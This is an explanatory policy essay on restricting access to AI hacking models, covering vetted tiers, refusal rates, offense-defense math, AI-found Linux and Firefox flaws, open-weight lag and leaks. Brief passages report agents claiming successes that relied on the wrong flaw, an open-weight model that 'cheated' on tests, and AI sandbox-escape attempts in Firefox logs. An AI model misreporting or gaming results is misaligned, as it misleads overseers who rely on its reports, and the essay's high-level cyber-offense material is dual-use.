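Many defenders complain that even approved access is too restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had high refusal rates before Daybreak expanded. In November, some security researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

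OpenAI's own figures give this complaint some support. The company tested how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Blue access barely raised GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance rate, from 1.5 percent with its ordinary safeguards to 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0 percent of the requests.

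The test doesn't measure the everyday work that Blue is meant for, such as reading malware or reviewing code, and a team that needs more can apply for Red. But ordinary defense sometimes requires an attack. A hospital technician who finds a possible flaw may need to exploit it on a test machine to learn whether it is real, and again to check that the repair worked. OpenAI puts validating exploits in Red, while Anthropic allows defenders to validate vulnerabilities in its lowest vetted tier. Anthropic's choice seems better, although the company warns that approved users may still be refused.

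A defender who is refused access can download an open-weight model, but so can an attacker, so the defender gets no head start. Britain's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the bigger jump that came with Mythos Preview. If they caught up in five months, a defender who was refused access for three of those months would have only two to make repairs.

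### Small organizations and poorer countries

Large companies have staff who can fill in applications, document their security and lobby for a place. A new firm with one tester, however skilled, can't meet Anthropic's conditions for Red Team access without an accreditation or similar proof. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 at launch to a set of American organizations, though it said it was working with the American government to admit others.

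Money is becoming a smaller obstacle. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

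Subsidies don't help an organization that can't pass the checks, but it may not need direct access. A clinic in Kenya benefits when a vetted maintainer repairs the open-source software it uses. OpenAI reported that its project with the security firm Trail of Bits had produced 661 repairs for open-source programs and that maintainers had accepted 458 of them. An approved security company could run the model on the clinic's homemade booking system and deliver the repairs, but the clinic would still have to find such a company and, in many cases, pay it.

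OpenAI says defenders everywhere need "democratized access" to its models and that a few people should not hold all the best defensive tools. Graded access can come close to that goal if many approved companies serve organizations that have no access of their own, but it would be a poor substitute if they served only customers who already had good security.

### Privacy

Vetted users give up some privacy. Anthropic asks independent researchers for photo ID, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September. A researcher who looks for government spyware on activists' phones may have good reason not to give a foreign company a passport and a record of the work. The stored requests can also be dangerous, since they may describe unrepaired flaws.

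The companies can reduce this drawback without giving up monitoring. Anthropic is developing a system that lets business customers keep the data on cloud storage they control. Automated checks would scan for misuse there, and the customer's own staff would do any human review by default. The system was not yet generally available in early December, and it won't help independent researchers much because it is designed for enterprises. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers keep their usage out of model training, but the company can still monitor them.

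An advantage of grading by capability is that people who only want a general model can avoid these identity checks. The spyware researcher has a harder choice between an open-weight model, which offers privacy but may be less capable, and the model for vetted users, which offers more help but keeps a record of who asked for it.

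## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Companies vet the users of their hacking models because they fear that attackers would gain more than defenders if everyone got the same model at once. If they are wrong, vetting mostly delays the people who need the models for defense. Both sides of the dispute accept that wide access helps attackers as well as defenders. Mark Zuckerberg thinks defenders will gain more, at least in cybersecurity, while Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think attackers will gain more from some abilities, especially expert virology.

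The risk of wide access depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a capability, once it has spread, helps attackers more than defenders. The balance could favor attackers even though honest users greatly outnumber criminals. For example, a model could make a million technicians slightly quicker at their jobs and give ten criminals the one skill they lacked.

### When publication helps defense

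Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. Publication prompts users to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) agree that disclosing software flaws often favors defense, but object that AI researchers have applied this conclusion to their own field, where it may not hold.

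In their account, the balance depends partly on whether an adequate defense is possible. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user, but no similar fix can stop people from mistaking a cloned voice for a real one. Even if banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, people can still be fooled by callers who clone a relative's voice and ask for money.

The balance also depends on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge on their own. If criminals already know about a flaw, they learn nothing new when it is published, and their victims benefit a good deal. Publication helps criminals a lot when they would otherwise have needed another ten years to find the flaw.

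A published report of a security flaw describes one flaw in one program, often together with the repair. Releasing a model that can find flaws lets people look for ones that nobody has reported yet, so no repairs for them exist to publish alongside the model.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. They use contest success functions, which are formulas that give each side's chance of winning based on how much both invest. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, increases in investment by both sides favor attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

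For example, suppose two armies face each other across a 100-kilometer border. If each has a dozen soldiers, the defenders can't watch the whole border, and the attackers can walk through a gap. If each has 100,000, the defenders can post one soldier on every meter.

AI affects hacking in much the same way as hiring more researchers for both sides. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each with a probability p of finding any given flaw. If the program's owners install every patch, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). The last column of the table assumes the owners install only half of the patches.

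| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if owners install every repair | Usable flaws if owners install half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The number of usable flaws rises to 25 and then falls in the middle column, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, but it never falls in the last column. If owners install a fraction f of the repairs, the number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − f × p), and more searching eventually lowers it only if f is greater than one half. Each improvement in tools for finding flaws can therefore make a badly maintained system less safe, even when defenders have the same tools as attackers.

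These averages understate the attackers' advantage, because one usable flaw may be enough. If owners install everything, attackers are almost certain to have at least one usable flaw when p is 90 percent. The chance is still 63 percent when p is 99 percent, and it falls to about 10 percent when p is 99.9 percent. Some targets are harder to attack because they have several layers of protection, and an attacker needs a flaw in each.

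The calculation also assumes that both sides search equally hard and independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favors whoever searches first. Defenders may also be able to pay for more computing, as Zuckerberg expects. If defenders found 99 percent of the flaws and attackers found 50 percent, attackers would have an average of 0.5 usable flaws instead of 25. But defenders have to keep searching, whereas a criminal can stop paying after one success.

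### Finding flaws in Firefox and Linux

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla had released fixes for many of them by November 6, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* later reported that Mozilla had patched them.

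Firefox was a hard target because earlier models had already searched it for flaws. SecurityWeek reported that 271 flaws were found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Either the earlier searches had missed many flaws or new code had introduced them, and in both cases Firefox still had flaws for attackers to find. Attackers may eventually find none. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people can't understand. If he is right, the number of flaws left to find should shrink.

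Defenders can also block many attacks with one change. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain an intruder, by tampering with objects called prototypes that other parts of the program rely on. Instead of repairing these one at a time, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the logs later contained many AI attempts at this kind of escape, which the new design had stopped. A change like this makes some flaws useless before anyone has found them, so defenders don't have to find every flaw.

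OpenAI's Linux project was much larger. In mid-October, its AI agents searched the latest version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7 percent of the total. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours. A third took 30 hours to reproduce 1,724 of them on isolated machines. More agents then wrote attacks for the most promising ones.

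After merging duplicates, OpenAI had working attacks for 948 flaws, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. An attacker would need to get onto the machine first, so these flaws are less dangerous on their own than ones that work over the internet, but they are very useful later in a break-in. In a sample of 166 attacks, the researchers counted ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. This is consistent with Holley's view, because a new technique can exploit a familiar kind of flaw.

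The run cost $1,213,430, or a little under $1,280 per flaw. A software company could easily pay that to protect a product with a billion users. A criminal gang could too, but it would have to build a similar system and get a model that would do the work.

### Getting the repairs installed

The agents wrote repairs for all 948 flaws, but getting them adopted took longer. When OpenAI finished the search and its own analysis, ten days after starting, the kernel's maintainers had put repairs for 61 of the flaws into the official version. Another 43 had repairs in a preliminary version, and 299 were at the stage of reports and public discussion. The remaining 545, more than half, had apparently not got that far.

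Ten days is a short time, and OpenAI was sending the most serious flaws first, as the Linux developers had suggested. Its staff check each attack, repair and severity rating before a report goes out. They have good reason to, because 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed in an early run relied on a different flaw from the one assigned. By early November OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

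The same article reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 were presumably already known, but could still be exploited on the system OpenAI tested. A shortage of people to fix flaws seems to have been a problem before AI found more of them.

Maintainers seem to be catching up. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on November 8 that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true." OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* also describes the maintainers as moving quickly.

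However, a fix to the official kernel doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. The companies that package Linux have to include it, phone makers have to adapt it for their models, and owners have to install it and often restart the device. Meanwhile the fix is public, so attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI models can speed up that comparison too. In *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview, the British intelligence agency GCHQ warns that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation was already shrinking and that AI will very likely shorten it further.

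Industrial equipment is harder to protect than phones. Plant operators can't restart it every time a fix is released, and GCHQ notes that much of it was never designed with security in mind. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, tested one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from its ordinary computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong.

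Developers and selected partners made all of these findings using hosted models. The findings are strong evidence that AI can help defenders, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the model. If a million people used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Linux, most of the reports they sent to the same few maintainers would be duplicates. Wide access would help more with neglected programs like the clinic's booking system, provided the clinic has someone who can act on the results. The GCHQ interview describes a divide between organizations that can use AI for defense and those that can't as the biggest emerging risk.

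Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more optimistic. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, he says the new models are "democratizing pentesting," meaning that many more people can test systems by attacking them. British officials have used the models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. But a government has staff to fix those flaws, which a small organization may lack. OpenAI seems to have recognized this problem in June, when it said it wanted to "democratize patching." A small organization would probably gain more from help with patching than from a better tool for testing its own systems.

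### A test of attack without defense

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the result of its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models took over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. AISI had not planted any route for them to find.

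The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and had separate sections for corporate work, management and research. The models had a computer that could reach the network, but no login credentials. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no advice. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

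Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, since a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would still succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about 7 percent of the time, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was very large.

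Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
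- The software lacked any updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

The network was also small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud, although most companies now do. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but their success rate could be lower against a company with an active security team.

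Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took a similar view. He said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security the NCSC commonly sees. He expects open-weight models of similar ability during 2027.

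Other testing shows that strong targets can still withstand attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular describes a test it ran on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite."

Neither test measures the offense-defense balance, because only the attacker had the model. To measure it, AISI could give defenders the same model and some time to prepare the network before the attack. A company could already do something similar on its own network. At $168 a run, 100 practice attacks would cost $16,800, less than many firms pay for a single professional test. The company would then have to fix the weaknesses they exposed. The NCSC now advises organizations to install security updates within hours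 rather than days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't update. Many hospitals and town councils would find this much harder than paying for the practice attacks.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and governments are already using AI in attacks. The Straits Times reports that recent targets of separate AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Google has disrupted what Expert Insights describes as the first campaign to use an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw.

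Google's threat intelligence group reported in October 2026 that the number of security flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers exploited had risen similarly. More disclosures can be good news, because they include flaws that defenders found first. But if both numbers doubled, attackers were exploiting about the same share of disclosed flaws, and twice as many in total. Even a smaller share would not by itself make a hospital safer, because its risk depends on how many flaws attackers exploit.

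We can't tell from the figures how many of the attackers used AI, or how much damage they did. Some may have worked without AI, reading the disclosures and attacking whoever was slow to update. The numbers fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where growing effort on both sides helps attackers, but they would also fit a temporary surge that ends when defenders have worked through the backlog. They also don't separate the effect of wide access from that of more capable models, since criminals may have used hosted models, open-weight models or both.

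### Harm compared with what?

An attack that used an open-weight model might have happened without one. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for assessing open models by their "marginal risk," the harm they add beyond what people can already do with existing tools, after accounting for defenses. For example, using an open model to write a scam email adds little marginal risk if the criminal could have copied an equally good email from the web and a spam filter would have stopped both.

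The paper sets out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. The analyst names a specific threat, describes how serious it is without open models, and identifies the defenses that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose one kind of fraud costs people $100 million a year, and releasing an open model would raise that to $130 million if nobody reacted. If banks used the same model to prevent $40 million of the fraud, losses would fall to $90 million, so the marginal risk of the release would be negative. If they prevented only $10 million, losses would rise to $120 million. Studies that count only the increase to $130 million leave out the banks' defense, and those that treat the $40 million reduction as certain assume that banks will act.

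Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models differed by threat. They judged it to be low at the time for automatically finding software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, for which good defenses were hard to identify. Their method still works, but their judgment about software is now too old to rely on, because the models they assessed couldn't have produced 948 working attacks on Linux.

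Marginal risk can also mislead if analysts compare each new model only with the one before. Ten releases that each increase the harm by 10 percent will together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single increase looks very important. Analysts can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the models came out.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

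In biology, the usual baseline for measuring uplift from AI is the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The two groups began with similar laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

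The participants attempted a set of ordinary laboratory tasks that together resemble part of a virologist's work. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others), but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

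The result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, and evidence against the most alarming predictions of that period. Physical skill, patience and practice seem to have mattered more than information, which supports Zuckerberg's view that knowledge is not the main barrier.

But the trial couldn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter, such as doubling a terrorist group's chance of success. The percentages represent four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. If AI had doubled the number of finishers from five to ten, a trial of this size would probably still have found no significant difference.

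The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist might gain less from a model, or more, by understanding its advice well enough to carry it out. An attacker might have years to practice, money for equipment, and colleagues.

Novices gained much more in a study that involved only computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Those with AI models answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, while those with only the internet answered about 5 percent. On one coding task, AI raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with AI often came close to experts or beat them. The exception to these gains was a set of long written answers about virology, where the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

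Together the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners far more with the thinking than with the laboratory work. That gap could close if models get better at guiding people through physical work, or if attackers can send the work to a commercial laboratory. Checks at DNA suppliers and contract laboratories would then matter even more.

The models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of the Zero Energy test and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so we shouldn't assume that later models will fail where an earlier one did. Laboratory skill may not improve as abruptly as hacking, because a model can practice hacking on a computer millions of times but can't practice handling cells that way. Only new trials can show whether it has, and they take months to run while new models come out every few weeks. A developer deciding whether to publish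 the weights of a current model therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from 2025.

### Software and disease

Wide access is most likely to favor defenders when software has active maintainers and updates automatically. One repair to Firefox protects every user who receives it, large companies can spend more on searching for flaws than most criminals can, and a redesign can make a whole class of attacks useless. Even then, it helps to give defenders access to a new model first, because otherwise attackers can search the same code on the day the model is released.

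By contrast, the owners of old industrial equipment, neglected servers and small organizations' homemade programs may never install half the repairs. In the calculation above, that is enough for attackers to keep gaining as the tools improve. Even with access to GPT-6 Cyber, these owners may still have no technician to use it. Wide access could make these systems less safe for years, unless somebody pays to repair, replace or disconnect them.

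With disease, the deciding factors mostly favor attackers. A single release of a pathogen can be enough to start an outbreak, and more computing power can speed up vaccine design but not delivery. The novice trial is evidence that few people could have used a mid-2025 model to start an outbreak, but not that giving everyone a better model would help defenders more than attackers.

The balance in biology could shift toward defenders. The air filters in Vitalik Buterin's scenario, like Mozilla's frozen prototypes, would work against many threats, including ones nobody has identified yet.

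## Whether restrictions hold when rivals publish their models

A developer that restricts access to its hacking model gives defenders time, but it can't control how much. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and let only selected organizations use it. At the end of August, a little under five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, that the selected organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws by then. GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks without human help, so by Anthropic's own account the defenders' head start is over.

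The warning is about one ability, and it compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, rather than the stronger Mythos 5 that followed in June. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic may benefit from alarm about free rivals, but other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

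### How far behind open-weight models are

We can't judge from one pair of models how long restrictions usually last. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, has tracked open-weight models released between May 2024 and December 2026. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method. He scores every model on one fixed version of a test index, because the usual index changes too often for comparisons across years. For each open-weight model, he measures how long before the release of its weights a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

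The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Most of the models were two to six months behind.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks models can finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

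Estimates of the gap in hacking alone are somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a gap of 5.7 months after testing models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

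| Measured by | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, on release day | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General, daily average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about when to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published it. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, but by then 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than a daily average, which also counts the weeks between releases.

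The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled results. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six.

The gap also varies by skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. AISI found that the same model was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attacker who wants a model to run a whole break-in may therefore have to wait longer than the short tests suggest.

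Several things could make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of that code played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so memorization doesn't necessarily mean the gap is wider than it looks, but it makes every score harder to interpret. Epoch AI's method also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, and Raschka's counts only closed models the public could use, so neither would include a model like Mythos Preview while only Anthropic's partners could use it.

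Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses 64 or more specialized chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best overall on the index Mozilla used. These hardware requirements keep the strongest models from a teenager with a gaming computer, but not from a criminal group that can rent machines, and certainly not from a government.

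Mozilla also calculates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. But a trend fitted to a few recent models isn't enough to show whether open-weight models could go on to take the lead.

### Independent development and distillation

A rival can develop the same ability without taking anything from the developer that restricted it. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) notes that Z.ai titled its announcement of the new model "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Programming and hacking use many of the same skills, so a company that trains a model to program better may well make it better at hacking too. American developers can't prevent this by vetting their own customers.

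The rival still has to choose to publish. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, wants the most advanced capabilities to be as open as possible, but the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model in the meantime. The research firm RedMonk finds that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Moonshot tightened its license terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. China has also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The gap could therefore widen even if Chinese developers keep improving, because they may publish less of what they make.

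Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is a cheaper way to catch up. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

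The White House argued in April that distilled models don't match the original's performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this used to be true but no longer consistently is, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3. The newsletter's *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot with being very good at building models.

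If rivals' progress comes mostly from distillation, American companies could lengthen their lead by policing their own services. If distillation contributes little, such policing would annoy customers and change almost nothing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks within five months, though very few organizations could use Mythos Preview and a company can distill only a model whose outputs it can get. Z.ai may have learned general skills from other American models, but it probably didn't learn to hack by copying Mythos Preview.

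### Leaks and unauthorized access

A leak can end a head start at any time, however far behind the competition is. Somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA model a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. If a developer's weights have a 2 percent chance of leaking each month, the chance of at least one leak over eight months is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 percent. A developer that plans on an eight-month head start should therefore make the most important repairs early.

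Hosting a model lets people use it without receiving the weights, but unapproved people can still get in. The small group that got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced did so without any rival publishing a model. That is less serious than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic could still cut off the intruders and the approved users could keep their head start. Approving more organizations increases the risk of unapproved access, since each has employees and passwords that somebody could misuse.

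### Removing a capability before release

A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to leave the dangerous ability out. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed hacking material from the text it used partway through training and from the exercises the model practiced on later, but kept the general programming work.

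Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. A version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 percent and the published version scored 81.0 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model had scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web. The precautions therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

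The loss may matter more in a long attack. If an attack had ten steps, each as hard as a test item, and the model had one try at each, the unfiltered version would complete the attack 37 percent of the time and the filtered version 12 percent. Real attackers can usually retry, so the practical difference would be smaller. Either way, everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a much better hacking tool than Moonshot had published before.

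Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The most capable hacking models belong to companies that let only vetted customers use them, so Moonshot could meet this aim and still give everyone an ability that only those customers had the month before.

Filtering has worked better in biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They were also hard to teach the material later.

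The difference makes sense because a model can write good software without having read about enhancing viruses, but it can hardly do so without understanding how programs fail. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to reason, so it should help most where the dangerous facts are hard to find elsewhere. The models in the biology study were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a larger model might work out more of what its developer left out. Filtering would also make a model less useful to legitimate virologists, though they could use a hosted model instead.

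### What a head start buys

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects dangerous capabilities to spread and thinks governments should plan for it. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner argues that the first developer to reach a new ability spends a great deal, but better chips and methods soon let others reach it for less. Toner calls the period when only a few organizations have the ability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use that time to repair software, improve its defenses against disease and learn what the new models can do. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time".

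On this view, a restriction can succeed even though it ends. Its value depends on how many vulnerable systems defenders fix before then. If they fix half of the remaining ones every 60 days, the share still vulnerable after t days is 0.5^(t/60).

| Head start | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Z.ai's delay) | 85% |
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release) | 48% |
| 120 days | 25% |
| About 140 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 20% |
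| 240 days | 6% |

Z.ai's two weeks were enough to warn a few software makers, but not to repair much. The first 120 days protect 75 percent of the systems, and the next 120 protect another 19 percent. A restriction therefore does most of its good early, but it burdens honest users for as long as it lasts.

Defenders might fix systems faster if everyone had the model from the start, but they would have to work four times as fast to limit exposure as much as a 120-day head start does. At the rate above, a vulnerable system takes about 87 days to fix on average. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, 1,000 vulnerable systems spend a total of about 87,000 days exposed to attackers who have it. With the head start, only 250 systems remain unfixed when attackers get the model, and the total falls to about 22,000 days. A fourfold speedup seems unlikely for big companies with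 vetted access, but it could happen for small organizations that the vetted companies never reach.

The calculation overstates how much restrictions help because it assumes that every system eventually gets fixed. If the owners of 20 percent of systems never install a fix, 40 percent are still exposed after a 120-day head start and 25 percent after a 240-day one.

Repairs can also help attackers once they have a capable model of their own. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A defender who starts repairing during the head start but ships the update after it ends may therefore be worse off than one who waits a week and ships everything at once.

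### Who pays for a temporary limit

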